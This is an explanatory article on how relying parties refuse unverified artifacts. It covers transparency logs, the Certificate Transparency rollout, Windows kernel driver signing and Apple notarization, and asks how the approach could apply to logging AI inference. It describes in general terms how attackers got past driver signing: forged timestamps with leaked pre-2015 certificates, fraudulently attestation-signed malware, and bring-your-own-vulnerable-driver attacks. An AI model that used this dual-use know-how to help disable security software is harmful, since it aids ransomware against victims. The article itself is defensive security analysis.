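# Refusing what cannot be verified: driver signing, notarization, container admission, email authentication and AI inference

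## What it means for a relying party to refuse

In computer security, a relying party is whoever must decide whether to accept something based on a proof. An operating system is a relying party when someone installs a driver, as is a mail server when it receives a message or a browser when it opens a website. The artifact is the thing the relying party accepts or refuses, such as a driver, a message or the software on a distant server. Some relying parties refuse any artifact without proof of its origin or of its entry in a public record. Windows applies such a rule to drivers, and macOS applies one to applications. Operators of Kubernetes, a system for running packaged server software, can apply one to the packages, called container images. Mail providers apply one to email, the Go programming language's tools apply one to software modules, and Apple's devices apply one to the servers that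 handle some of their AI requests.

Refusal matters because a proof that nobody requires is easy to leave out. If unsigned programs run as well as signed ones, a dishonest developer can skip signing, and the signatures on other programs don't protect users from his. The web is the clearest example of relying parties starting to require proof, because browsers made the change in public between 2015 and 2025.

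### One file, hashed, signed, logged and checked

Suppose Ana writes a small program that renames photographs and puts it on her website, and Ben wants to run it.

Ana first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint whose length doesn't depend on the file's size. With the common function SHA-256, it is 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the program produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. If Ben had the right hash from a reliable source, he could check his download by hashing it and comparing the two. But he usually has only Ana's website, and anyone who could swap the file there could also swap the hash printed beside it.

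Ana has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which she gives to everybody. To sign, she has her software combine the private key with the hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can use that signature to confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes.

Ben still needs to know that the public key is Ana's. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority, or CA. On the web, the CA's working certificate is itself signed by a root certificate that ships with the browser, as Hurst explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026). The browser follows the chain of certificates up until it reaches a root it already holds. Program signing works in much the same way, except that the operating system supplies the roots.

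Last, Ana submits the file's hash to a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect a removed or altered entry. The log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an example with seven entries; suppose Ana's is the fourth. The log's software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top hash remains, which the operator signs and publishes.

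Call the hashes of the third and fourth entries c and d, the combined hash of the first two entries g, and the combined hash of the last three l. To show Ben that Ana's entry is in the tree, the log needs to send him only c, g and l. Ben computes d from his own copy of the file and works upwards, with H(x, y) meaning the hash of x and y joined together:

- h = H(c, d), which covers the third and fourth entries
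- k = H(g, h), which covers the first four
- top hash = H(k, l), which covers all seven

If Ben's result equals the signed top hash, the entry is in the log, since a change to any entry would have changed the top hash. The list c, g, l is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds about one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs only around thirty.

The same arithmetic reveals whether an operator has changed or removed old entries. When the log held only its first four entries, its top hash was k. Anyone who kept k needs only l to compute the new top hash and confirm that those four entries are still there, unaltered. People who compare top hashes can also catch an operator who shows Ben a different tree from the one everybody else sees.

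Before the program starts, Ben's computer can hash the download, check Ana's signature, follow her certificate to a root and recompute the top of the log. That moment is the checkpoint, when the computer can inspect the file and still stop it from running.

### Who made it, who can see it, and whether it is safe

If every check passes, Ben knows that whoever holds Ana's key approved this file and that the file's hash is in a public log. He still doesn't know whether the program will delete his photographs. He could easily assume it won't, because "passed verification" sounds as if somebody has inspected the program.

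Even the claim about origin is limited, because a signature identifies a key, and the key identifies a person only while it stays secret. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering several private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone who guessed them could have signed certificates in eMudhra's name, and the signatures would have passed every mathematical test.

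Logging an artifact lets the person it harms find it, but does not mean that anyone has endorsed it. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not prevent a CA from issuing a bad certificate. If somebody steals Ana's key and signs a malicious version of her program, the log will contain an entry that she never made. But she has to check the log to notice it, and Ben may have run the program by then. To find out whether the program is safe, someone has to examine what it does.

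### Certificate Transparency, the reference point

The web's system of public certificate logs, Certificate Transparency, grew out of a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Laurie reports in the article *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar knew of the breach by 19 July, and that on 28 August someone used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have a record of all of them. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

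The remedy in the 2013 standard was to log every certificate publicly and eventually have browsers refuse unlogged ones, which would leave CAs little choice but to log. As Ayer (2025) explains in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, the CA sends a draft of the certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and the browser checks that it has enough of them from logs the browser recognises. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs, or three if the certificate lasts longer than 180 days, and at least two of the logs must have different operators.

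A receipt is weaker than an inclusion proof because it is only the operator's signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. Keeler (2025) acknowledged for Mozilla, in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, that browsers check this promise but not the log's tree. The standard's designers wanted pages to load without waiting for a log to answer, so auditors ask for the inclusion proofs afterwards. An attacker with a stolen CA key would therefore need at least two log operators to sign receipts and then fail to log the certificate. That is harder than stealing one CA's key, but the protection still depends on trusting the operators. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes how the company intends to close this gap with a new kind of certificate that is itself an inclusion proof. A list of CAs for these certificates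 is due in the third quarter of 2027.

Browsers began refusing unlogged certificates in stages. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe Chrome's stages in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* From early 2015, Chrome withheld a special display of the company's name from unlogged "extended validation" certificates, which CAs issue after extra checks. In 2016 it began to refuse new unlogged certificates from Symantec, a CA with a record of improper issuance. In late July 2018 it began to refuse every unlogged certificate from a public CA with an issue date after 30 April of that year. Apple's rule covers certificates issued after 15 October 2018, with enforcement scheduled for late that year (Spann and Basile, 2018, *Apple Program Updates*). On Apple's platforms, the connection fails if a certificate does not comply, in apps as well as in Safari, according to Wilson (2021) in *Apple's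 Next CT Policy Update*.

Firefox did not enforce the rule on desktop computers until 4 February 2025. Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement for phones on 11 November 2025, but a user soon reported on Mozilla's Bugzilla, in *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, that the new version still opened a test site that sent no receipts.

As far as the record shows, CAs responded to little besides the refusals. Google announced the 2015 rule in September 2013, but most CAs began putting receipts into the certificates it covered only in the month before the deadline. In the week ending 2 September 2018, about a month after the general rule took effect, Stark and colleagues found that 99.5% of the connections it covered complied. They attributed much of this to the fact that a fairly small number of CAs could comply on behalf of all their customers. Key pinning,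 an earlier protection, had required each site owner to act. Few did, and Chrome's developers decided to drop it.

Only the relying party's refusal enforces certificate logging. No rule forbids a CA from issuing an unlogged certificate, and Google does not count it as a fault, but the certificate fails to validate in Chrome. CAs do issue unlogged certificates to customers who want secrecy and don't need browsers to accept them.

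### How a refusal can be partial

A relying party in audit mode records verification failures but still accepts the artifact, while one in enforcement mode refuses it. Audit mode helps find mistakes before they disrupt users, but it doesn't stop attackers. In mid-2017, a company with many websites briefly served receipts from a log that slightly out-of-date copies of Chrome did not recognise. Chrome did not yet require receipts from those sites, so the mistake appeared as a dip in Google's statistics and no visitor noticed.

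Sometimes the relying party cannot carry out the check, for example because the network is down or its list of logs is stale. It fails open if it accepts the artifact anyway and fails closed if it refuses. Browsers fail open here. Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule once it has gone 70 days without a fresh list. When Tong (2026) asked in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* whether Apple did something similar, Apple's Bailey Basile gave a figure of 60 days. If browsers failed closed, old copies would reject legitimate sites because their lists lack the newer logs. A bug in autumn 2016 had a similar effect when outdated copies of Chrome rejected large numbers of properly logged sites, and some users switched to another browser. But failing open lets anyone who can keep a machine from updating for ten weeks switch off the check.

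Chrome's cut-off of 30 April 2018 was a legacy exception, a rule that keeps accepting older artifacts that don't meet the new requirement. Stark and colleagues concede that it also let backdated certificates through. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* records that the logs exposed the Chinese CA WoSign backdating certificates. Web certificates expire, so within a few years the exception no longer covered any valid ones, but an exception for artifacts that never expire would have no natural end. A relying party can also choose not to grant an exception. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives 15 March 2027 as the day Chrome will stop accepting CAs that use P-256 keys, a common type, and Hurst notes that the rule will apply to certificates of any age. About a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from such CAs today, though nearly all of those will expire before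 the deadline.

An override lets a user or administrator accept what the check would refuse. Chrome gave administrators one early. In *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, O'Brien (2018) told CAs that organisations would be able to turn the rule off for chosen addresses, or for CAs that serve only that organisation. Users got a button on the warning page. In the week ending 2 September 2018, they clicked through 49.0% of Chrome's warnings about missing receipts, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. At that rate, the warning would stop only about half of visitors under attack. It was still enough to make CAs comply, because their customers do not want a website that shows visitors a full-page warning.

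Revocation withdraws trust from a key, certificate or artifact that a relying party once accepted. After a researcher reported eMudhra's guessable keys on 17 October 2026, Chrome blocked the affected web keys at once and then dropped one of the company's root certificates. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* limits trust in the remaining root according to the date of a certificate's earliest log receipt. The limit uses that date because it comes from the log, while the issue date is written by the CA, which can falsify it.

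Log operators can also lose their trusted status. In February 2017, after a cloud outage, a log run by the company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of itself. An outside researcher's software detected this, and Chrome disqualified the log. Fewer than 2,000 certificates were affected. Revoking a key or a log does more damage when more artifacts depend on it. In early 2018, by Stark and colleagues' count, disqualifying one pair of logs would have invalidated the certificates of 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

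Refusal also affects honest people, and often harms someone other than whoever made the mistake. In December 2025 Ayer found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected, mostly because the CAs had used logs that not every browser yet accepted, though the site owners had done nothing wrong. One reader wrote that a relative's business website was showing security warnings in Safari, and that the relative could not get a competent answer from the hosting company.

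### The question for AI

Running a trained AI model to produce an output is called inference. Suppose a government or a group of companies wanted every use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to be logged. Somebody could still run the model without logging it. Could anyone then be in a position to refuse that use, or its results?

The browser's role is hard to reproduce for AI inference. A website's certificate is worth very little until a visitor's browser accepts it, but a person who has got a working program or a chemical recipe from a model already has what they wanted. The refusal would have to come before that, from the hardware or the data centre, or later, from someone who needs a record before acting on the output. It isn't obvious that any of them is well placed to refuse.

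The existing systems are the best evidence available on what the right place looks like, and the same questions apply to each:

1. Who refuses? It may be the user's own machine, a company in the middle, or the party with the most to gain from accepting.
2. At what checkpoint, and is there a way round it?
3. What exactly does the relying party check: origin, public record, some test of safety, or only a promise of one of these?
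4. Who pays when it refuses something legitimate?
5. What exceptions exist, including legacy exceptions, overrides and failing open?
6. How does the relying party withdraw trust, how fast, and what breaks when it does?

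## Windows kernel driver signing

A driver is a program that lets an operating system work with a device such as a printer or a graphics card. Antivirus products and the anti-cheat systems in online games also install drivers, even though they have no device to operate, because drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, hardware and every other program. A driver can access another program's memory or a protected file without the kernel's permission, which an ordinary program needs. Magdy and Zohdy explain in *An In-Depth Look at Windows Kernel Threats* that all the code in the Windows kernel shares one memory space, so one malicious driver is enough to compromise the whole machine.

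Intruders who already have an administrator's account still want to get into the kernel, because code running there can tamper with antivirus services, important system processes and the kernel's memory. EURECOM, a French research institute, explains that modern versions of Windows stop even administrators from doing this.

Windows can check a driver effectively when it loads. Someone has to save the driver to disk and ask Windows to load it, so Windows can check the signature before any of the driver's code runs. A driver that Windows won't load is also useless to whoever wrote it, much as an unlogged certificate is useless to most websites. The check has to happen before the driver starts, because a running driver has as much power as the code that would be checking it.

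The relying party is therefore the user's own computer, which enforces Microsoft's rule even against its administrator, who might be an intruder. Some owners object. Chappell, in *Licensed Driver Signing in Windows 10*, asks why he should need Microsoft's signature to run his own driver on his own machine. He accepts much of the usual answer, that drivers are so powerful that other people need protection from one that may not stay where its author promised to keep it. But he argues that Windows could distinguish the owner's computers from other people's. Secure Boot, a firmware feature that lets only approved software start the machine, relies on a master key that can represent ownership. An owner could use that key to approve a driver, which Windows would then load only on that owner's computers. Chappell found that Windows 10 already contained the code for this, but that Microsoft had enabled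 it only for specially licensed editions.

### Cross-signing, attestation signing and certification

Early versions of Windows did not require drivers to be signed. According to Magdy and Zohdy, anyone who could compile a driver could load it, crashes were common, and nobody could trace a faulty driver to its author. In 2006 Microsoft announced that the 64-bit edition of Windows Vista would refuse unsigned kernel drivers. Later 64-bit versions do the same, according to Microsoft's *Driver Signing*. The 32-bit editions of Vista and Windows 7 still accepted unsigned drivers.

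Publishers have had three ways to get a signature that Windows accepts. In the oldest, cross-signing, the publisher bought a certificate from an outside certificate authority (CA). Microsoft had issued that CA a "cross-certificate", which made Windows trust it for drivers. The publisher then signed its own drivers, and Microsoft never saw them. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026), writing for Microsoft, concedes that the CAs vetted publishers with varying care and that the programme gave no assurance about the code. Publishers also had to guard their own private keys, and thieves stole some of them.

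In attestation signing, the publisher registers with Microsoft's Hardware Dev Center, which requires an extended validation certificate, and uploads the driver. Microsoft scans the driver and signs it if it finds no problems. Despite the similar name, attestation signing is unrelated to remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software a distant machine is running.

Full certification under the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP) also requires the publisher to run a set of laboratory tests and send Microsoft the results. In its *Driver Signing Policy*, Microsoft presents attestation signing as a route for test systems and asks publishers of production drivers to submit test results. But its *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements* lists both attestation signing and full certification as ways to obtain a valid signature. The laboratory tests show whether a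 driver is compatible with Windows and the hardware. To catch malicious drivers, Microsoft relies on its scan and on knowing who the publisher is.

Security researchers often use "WHCP" for both routes. When Group-IB, a security company, describes how to submit a driver through WHCP, it lists the steps for attestation signing. Its counts of WHCP abuse, given below, therefore don't show that malicious drivers passed the laboratory tests.

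### The 2015 rule and its exceptions

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that Windows 10 would load new kernel drivers only if Microsoft had signed them. Windows 10 came out that July, but Microsoft (2016) admitted that Windows had not enforced the rule, which had "remained only a policy statement" because of technical problems and because the industry wasn't ready. Chappell instead remembers Microsoft quietly relaxing the rule in the second release of Windows 10, late in 2015.

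Enforcement began in 2016 with Windows 10 version 1607 and covered only new drivers on fresh installations with Secure Boot on. Computers upgraded from an earlier version still accepted cross-signed drivers, as did those with Secure Boot off. Windows also allowed drivers needed at startup, because blocking one could prevent the machine from booting, but a compatibility tool removed them afterwards.

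The most important exception allowed Windows to load a cross-signed driver if the publisher's certificate was issued before 29 July 2015. Chrome's exception for older web certificates ended as those certificates expired, but a driver's signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. A timestamping service can record when a publisher signs a driver, and Windows then judges the signature as of that date. A driver signed and timestamped in 2009 with a certificate that was valid at the time therefore still passes today. Because the exception did not expire on its own, it remained in the default rules for nearly ten years.

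### Old certificates on new drivers

Microsoft meant the exception for existing drivers, but the test is based on the age of the certificate. Anyone with the private key for a certificate issued before the cut-off could therefore sign a new driver that qualified for the exception, provided the signature also appeared to be old.

In 2023 Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, reported that attackers had used this gap to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without submitting any of them to Microsoft. The attackers used free tools, public since 2018 and 2019, that falsify a signature's date. The researchers also found a file on the code-sharing site GitHub that held more than a dozen suitable certificates with their keys and passwords. Some of the certificates came from the 2015 leak of data from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software. Developers of game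 cheats used the same tools, and so did at least one software pirate, who removed the copy protection from a commercial driver and then re-signed it so that Windows would load it.

In response, Microsoft blocked every certificate Talos had named, but the block did not cover leaked certificates that nobody had reported. Driver signing has no public log like the one that gave Chrome trustworthy dates for eMudhra's certificates, so Windows had to rely on a timestamp that the attackers could forge.

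### Malicious drivers that Microsoft signed

Other attackers got Microsoft to sign their drivers. Trend Micro, a security company, lists the early cases. Netfilter, which researchers reported in June 2021, helped players in China cheat in online games by faking their location. FiveSys, from October 2021, stole gamers' passwords and hijacked their in-game purchases.

The third case was more serious. SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses* (2022) describes Poortry, a driver built to shut down security software, which the company found in break-ins at telecoms and outsourcing firms. Microsoft had not signed the first version the company saw, but it had signed the next two. A different group used a similar driver before deploying ransomware against a target in the medical industry. SentinelOne suspects that one supplier was getting drivers signed and selling them to several gangs.

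Microsoft (2022) concluded in its advisory ADV220005 that several developer accounts had abused the programme and that nobody had compromised its systems. The accounts submitted another malicious driver on 29 September 2022, which led Microsoft to suspend them in early October, according to the advisory as quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft-Signed Malicious Drivers Usher In EDR-Killers, Ransomware* (2022). Microsoft had itself signed the malicious drivers that the accounts sent in, so no one had stolen a key or forged a signature. FortiGuard Labs' *Threat Actors Abused Signed Microsoft Drivers* cites a report by the security firm Mandiant whose title describes the drivers as "attestation signed malware", so the attackers probably used the lighter route.

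The problem was larger than that. Brandt (2023), in *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*, reports that the security company Sophos later found 133 malicious drivers. Microsoft had signed 100 of them, 17 had other signatures, and 16 were unsigned. Most of the 100 were built to disable security software, and the rest were rootkits, programs that hide in a system and give an intruder lasting control. The makers seem to have written one parent driver and run it through obfuscation software, sometimes dozens of times, to produce variants they could submit separately. Few legitimate drivers are obfuscated like this, so the obfuscation alone might have been a reason to examine them more closely. Microsoft blocked the drivers in July 2023 and gave much the same explanation as before, that a few developer accounts had abused the programme (Microsoft, 2023).

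In the widest count, Group-IB linked more than 620 malicious drivers, more than 80 certificates and more than 60 WHCP accounts to attackers from 2020 to early 2025. The number of drivers peaked in 2022 at over 250, and Group-IB thinks the later fall is probably due to closer attention from the security industry. The totals are a minimum because they include only drivers that somebody caught. Over the same period, attackers came to use Microsoft's own signing programme more than cross-signing, so the 2015 rule had moved much of the abuse to that programme.

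The identity check is the weak point. To get an extended validation certificate, a company must prove that it legally exists and has an address and a working telephone number. Group-IB notes that most of this happens on paper, and that the main human contact is a phone call. One criminal group registered fake companies in the United States and Britain, obtained certificates in their names and sold the certificates for $260 to $15,000 each. Another company, with no visible business, began signing malicious drivers within two months of its creation.

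A single signature can also let in a lot of unsigned code. About 32% of the drivers in Group-IB's collection were loaders, which bring more code into the kernel. In 2023, Trend Micro described a Microsoft-signed loader that fetched unsigned components from the attackers' servers and placed them in memory itself. Windows never inspected them because it checks only what its own loader handles.

### Genuine drivers with flaws

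An attacker can use a legitimate driver with a suitable flaw instead of a malicious one. Some manufacturers' drivers let a program stop any process or change any part of memory without checking whether the program is authorized to do so. An intruder with administrator rights can install such a driver on a machine that never had it and use it to disable the antivirus. The driver's signature is valid because a real company signed the file and nobody has altered it. Researchers call this technique "bring your own vulnerable driver", or BYOVD.

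Ransomware gangs now routinely exploit flawed drivers. In March 2026 ESET, a Slovak security company, reported that it was tracking almost 90 tools that attackers use to disable security software before they encrypt a victim's files. Of these, 54 exploit a total of 35 flawed drivers. Another 15 are anti-rootkit utilities or other freely available software, and seven are simple scripts. Attackers copy published code from one another and can swap one driver for another with little work. One gang, Warlock, has abused at least nine drivers, and in recent attacks it has sometimes tried dozens of tools on the same victim until one worked, so blocking a single driver does not stop an intruder like this for long.

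*Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for abused drivers that nobody had yet reported. The researchers started with 917 signed drivers already known to be vulnerable, taken from Microsoft's blocklist and the volunteer-maintained catalogue LOLDrivers. They added 5,589 signed drivers with no such record, each of which used at least one function that attackers often abuse. They then searched the malware database VirusTotal for programs that save these drivers to disk. They kept only programs that nearly all antivirus engines flagged or hardly any did, and removed near-duplicates, which left 8,779 programs and 773 drivers. They ran each program for two minutes on a virtual Windows 10 machine and used the software layer beneath Windows, where malware can't easily interfere, to record what the driver did.

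Only about a third of the programs loaded a driver. Among the drivers with no record, 48 did something suspicious, but most of the recorded incidents involved an irregular use of memory that can result from bad programming, so the 48 are better treated as leads than as confirmed abuses. After checking by hand, the team reported seven previously unknown vulnerable drivers to Microsoft and the manufacturers, although their results section counts six confirmed attacks. One of the drivers was an old component that Microsoft had signed. Its flaw had been public since 2010, but the driver was still missing from Microsoft's blocklist.

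Seven is probably an undercount. Attackers exploit many flawed drivers by reading and writing kernel memory, and the researchers could not track every such read and write without slowing the system too much. When they tested the method on drivers known to be vulnerable, it detected suspicious behaviour in only 44 of the 106 that loaded.

### Why revocation did not reach the kernel

When a CA learns that someone has stolen a publisher's key, it can revoke the certificate by adding it to a published list. The Windows kernel does not check these lists. According to Huntress, a security company, this is because many drivers load before the network is available and because the lookups would slow down every start. Even if an administrator copies a revocation list onto the machine by hand, the kernel ignores it.

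In an intrusion that Huntress saw in February 2026, an attacker with stolen remote-access credentials installed a driver from EnCase, a forensic investigation product, and used it to target a list of 59 security processes. Windows loaded the driver even though its certificate, issued in December 2006, had expired in January 2010 and the CA had later revoked it. Windows accepted it because the timestamp showed that the publisher had signed the driver while the certificate was valid, the certificate was older than the 2015 cut-off, and the kernel had no record of the revocation. Huntress stopped the attack before the intruder could deploy ransomware.

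Such drivers are common. Magdy and Zohdy found that the number of drivers with revoked signatures submitted to one malware collection each year rose from about 2,400 in 2015 to more than 15,000 in 2021.

Withdrawing trust from a driver does work when Microsoft builds the block into Windows. The July 2023 update stopped the drivers that Sophos had reported from loading. Microsoft keeps a separate blocklist for flawed drivers and identifies most of them by hash. Blocking individual files lets Microsoft stop one bad driver, whereas revoking the company's certificate might break everything else the company has signed. But somebody first has to find and report the driver, and Huntress says that Microsoft updates the list only once or twice a year, with each major release of Windows. An attacker can also evade a hash block by altering the file, if the change doesn't invalidate its signature. ESET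 recalls a case from February 2025 in which attackers had made more than 2,500 variants of one vulnerable driver, and a fault in how Windows checks signatures left all of them valid.

### What signing cost attackers

Malware researchers think the signing rule curbed rootkits, despite the many ways around it. Magdy and Zohdy write that rootkits were a routine part of intrusions before Vista, but that afterwards they cost more to build and fewer attackers had the skill. The makers of ZeroAccess, a widespread rootkit, moved it out of the kernel when signing was introduced. ESET says that rootkits flourished before Microsoft enforced signing and are now largely rare in ordinary cybercrime. SentinelOne credits the rule with holding rootkits back for years but warns that the effect is fading.

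Magdy and Zohdy's own figures begin in 2015, nine years after Microsoft announced the rule, so they can't be used to compare the years before and after it. Microsoft also introduced signing together with PatchGuard, a defence that stops drivers from altering key parts of the kernel, and no one has separated the effects of the two.

The later figures are at least consistent with the idea that signing made the kernel harder to attack. Magdy and Zohdy analysed about 60 notable kernel attacks between April 2015 and October 2022. Espionage groups, which tend to have money and patience, accounted for 43% of them and ransomware for 16%. Nearly half of the attacks bypassed the signing check, mostly by using flawed drivers or by switching the check off with tools meant for developers. Another 29% passed the check with stolen, purchased or fraudulently obtained signatures. The remaining 23% avoided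 it by attacking the firmware or the code that starts Windows. Attackers would not have needed these methods if Windows had still loaded unsigned drivers.

But getting past the signing requirement now costs little for anyone who expects a ransom. A certificate can cost as little as $260, and ESET has seen ready-made tools for disabling security software on sale for hundreds to thousands of dollars. Published code for exploiting flawed drivers is free. Magdy and Zohdy also found that public reports of kernel attacks rose from four in 2015 to 20 in the first ten months of 2022, although some of that increase may reflect closer attention. Signing most likely shut out casual attackers and imposed a cost on the rest, who learned to keep it down. It also forced many of those who remained to work through someone else's flawed driver, which limits them to what that driver can do.

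### The April 2026 policy

Microsoft closed the cross-signing programme to new certificates in 2021, and the existing certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust drivers that publishers had already signed with them. In March 2026 Waxman announced that this would end. Under the new policy, Windows loads a kernel driver by default only if it has a WHCP signature or appears on an allow list of reputable cross-signed drivers. Microsoft drew up the list from two years of data on which drivers people's machines load. Neither Waxman nor Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* mentions attestation signing, so it isn't clear from them how the policy treats drivers signed that way.

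The policy arrived with the April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025. It does not take effect at once. Each machine goes through these steps:

1. The machine starts in evaluation mode, a form of audit mode, so drivers that the policy disallows still load.
2. Windows counts the hours of use and the restarts. It looks for 100 hours and three restarts, or two restarts on a server, so that it sees both the drivers that load at startup and those that load later.
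3. If a disallowed driver loads, Windows sets both counts back to zero.
4. Once the machine has reached both totals without loading a disallowed driver, Windows switches to enforcement by itself. From then on it refuses such drivers, and it goes on refusing them after a restart.

The design spares Microsoft most of the complaints a sudden change would have caused, because the evaluation detects machines that depend on an old driver. Waxman says it also protects people who use an old driver only occasionally, but that holds only if they use it often enough for it to load during the evaluation. An office computer that runs eight hours a day reaches 100 hours in less than three working weeks. If its owner connects an old scanner every other month, and the driver loads only then, enforcement could begin between two uses and the scanner would stop working. Microsoft advises people in this position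 to look for a newer driver or contact the manufacturer, which is little help if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

The owner can't override the policy for a single driver. They can turn the whole policy off, but only by switching off Secure Boot in the firmware settings and deleting the policy files before restarting. Microsoft requires these manual steps so that malicious software with administrator rights can't turn the policy off. Organisations that control their machines' Secure Boot keys can also sign their own policy, which allows drivers from signers they choose and works only on their machines. This is close to what Chappell had asked for, though few home users manage those keys.

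On a machine in enforcement mode, the policy closes the gap that Talos described. A new driver signed with a leaked certificate from before 2015 won't load, and neither will an old one like the EnCase driver unless Microsoft has put it on the allow list. Malicious drivers with a WHCP signature will still load, and by Group-IB's count attackers already preferred that kind of signature. Flawed drivers with a WHCP signature will also load until Microsoft blocks them individually.

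Many machines may never start enforcing the policy. If a computer loads a disallowed driver every time it starts, its counts never reach the required totals, and Microsoft has set no date after which Windows enforces the policy regardless. Reinstalling Windows also restarts the evaluation period. Waxman writes that all future versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server will enforce the policy, but doesn't say whether they will drop the evaluation period. Neither he nor Microsoft's support page gives an estimate of how many machines will switch to enforcement.

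Only machines that had already stopped using old drivers switch out of evaluation mode. They still gain some protection, because an intruder can no longer load an old driver on them. On a machine still in evaluation mode, Windows treats an intruder's cross-signed driver as it would an old printer's driver. It records the driver, loads it and restarts the count.

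## Apple notarization and Gatekeeper

Apple applies a similar rule to ordinary applications. A Mac will open a downloaded application without a security warning only if the developer has signed it and Apple has scanned a copy and found no malware. Apple calls this scan and approval notarization. Gatekeeper, a component of macOS, checks for this approval when someone first opens the application. Software from Apple's App Store doesn't need notarization because Apple checks it before listing it.

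The relying party is again the user's computer, which enforces its manufacturer's rule. But a Mac's owner can override Gatekeeper for a single application, whereas the new Windows policy doesn't let users make an exception for a single driver. Apple allows this deliberately. Snell (2026), in *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*, recalls a member of Apple's security team promising in 2018 that Apple would never prevent Mac users from running any code they wanted. Since then, Apple has made the override slower and more awkward to use, and many attackers have moved to methods that don't need the override.

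### From Ana's computer to Ben's

Suppose Ana now offers a Mac version of her photo-renaming program on her website. She joins Apple's developer programme and gets a Developer ID certificate from Apple, which acts as the certificate authority. Apple describes the rest of the process in *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* and *Customizing the notarization workflow*:

1. Ana signs the program. Her tools hash its parts, gather the hashes into a list and hash the list. The result, called a CDHash, identifies this exact build. She must also include a secure timestamp and turn on the "hardened runtime", a set of restrictions that, among other things, stops the program from loading other developers' code unless she declares an exception.
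2. She uploads the program to Apple's notary service, packed in a ZIP file, a disk image or an installer package.
3. Apple's servers scan it for malicious content and signing mistakes. No person reviews it, and Apple says that 98% of software gets through within 15 minutes.
4. If the scan finds nothing wrong, Apple signs the CDHash. This signed record is the ticket. Apple issues one for the uploaded file and one for each item nested inside it, and publishes them online where Gatekeeper can find them.
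5. Ana attaches the ticket to her program, which Apple calls stapling. Gatekeeper can then find the ticket even when Ben's Mac is offline. She can't staple a ticket to a ZIP file or to a bare command-line program, so for those Gatekeeper depends on the online copy.

When Ben downloads the program, his browser marks it with a quarantine attribute, which labels it as coming from elsewhere. The first time he opens it, Gatekeeper checks that an identified developer signed it, that nobody has altered it since, and that Apple notarized it. According to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, Gatekeeper also checks online whether the program contains known malware and whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. If it finds no problem, it asks Ben to confirm that he wants to open the program.

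### What a ticket proves

A notarization ticket proves only that Apple received a copy of the code, checked it for malware and found none that it knew of, as Apple explains in *App code signing process in macOS*. A program can therefore pass even if it contains malware that Apple does not yet recognize.

The ticket doesn't show that the developer submitted the program either, because Apple lets anyone in the distribution chain do that. In *The True and False Security Benefits of Mac App Notarization* (2019), the Mac developer Jeff Johnson originally argued that notarization protects a developer whose signing key is stolen, since the thief would also need the password to the developer's Apple account. That September another developer, Thomas Clement, found that a stranger had notarized the latest version of his app. Johnson withdrew the argument, because a thief could evidently sign a program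 with Ana's key and notarize it from another account without her knowledge.

There were other cases like Clement's. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* (2021), an article on Howard Oakley's blog about Macs, reports that someone had quietly notarized large numbers of old apps, which surprised several of their developers. Nobody outside Apple knew who had done it, though some people guessed that it was done on Apple's behalf.

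A public log would make it easier to notice such submissions. Apple keeps a copy of everything it notarizes and a record of the software signed with each developer's key, but a developer must discover an unauthorized version before she can ask Apple to revoke its ticket. Anyone with a copy of a Mac program can test whether Apple notarized it, but nobody outside Apple can list what it has approved or detect an entry that Apple has removed or changed. As a result, outsiders usually learn about notarized malware only when somebody finds a copy. Apple has chosen not to publish a log of notarized software, although it publishes one for the software on its AI servers.

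### From an optional service to a refusal

Apple opened its notary service in June 2018 and at first made it optional. In 2019, macOS 10.14.5 required notarization for developers with new certificates and for new kernel extensions, the Mac's equivalent of kernel drivers. macOS Catalina, released that autumn, extended the requirement to all Developer ID software built after 1 June 2019.

Apple temporarily relaxed its notarization requirements just before Catalina came out. *Notarizing Your Mac Software for macOS Catalina* (2019), dated 3 September, let developers notarize software that lacked the hardened runtime or a secure timestamp, or that included parts they had not signed themselves. The full requirements took effect on 3 February 2020. Software notarized before that date would continue to run, according to *Update to Notarization Prerequisites* (2019).

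Apple still relaxes some notarization requirements for old releases and encourages developers to submit them. This exception is safer than the one Microsoft made for old driver certificates. Each ticket covers one exact build that Apple has received, so an attacker still has to get a new program past Apple's scan. On Windows, an attacker needed only a leaked certificate and a false date.

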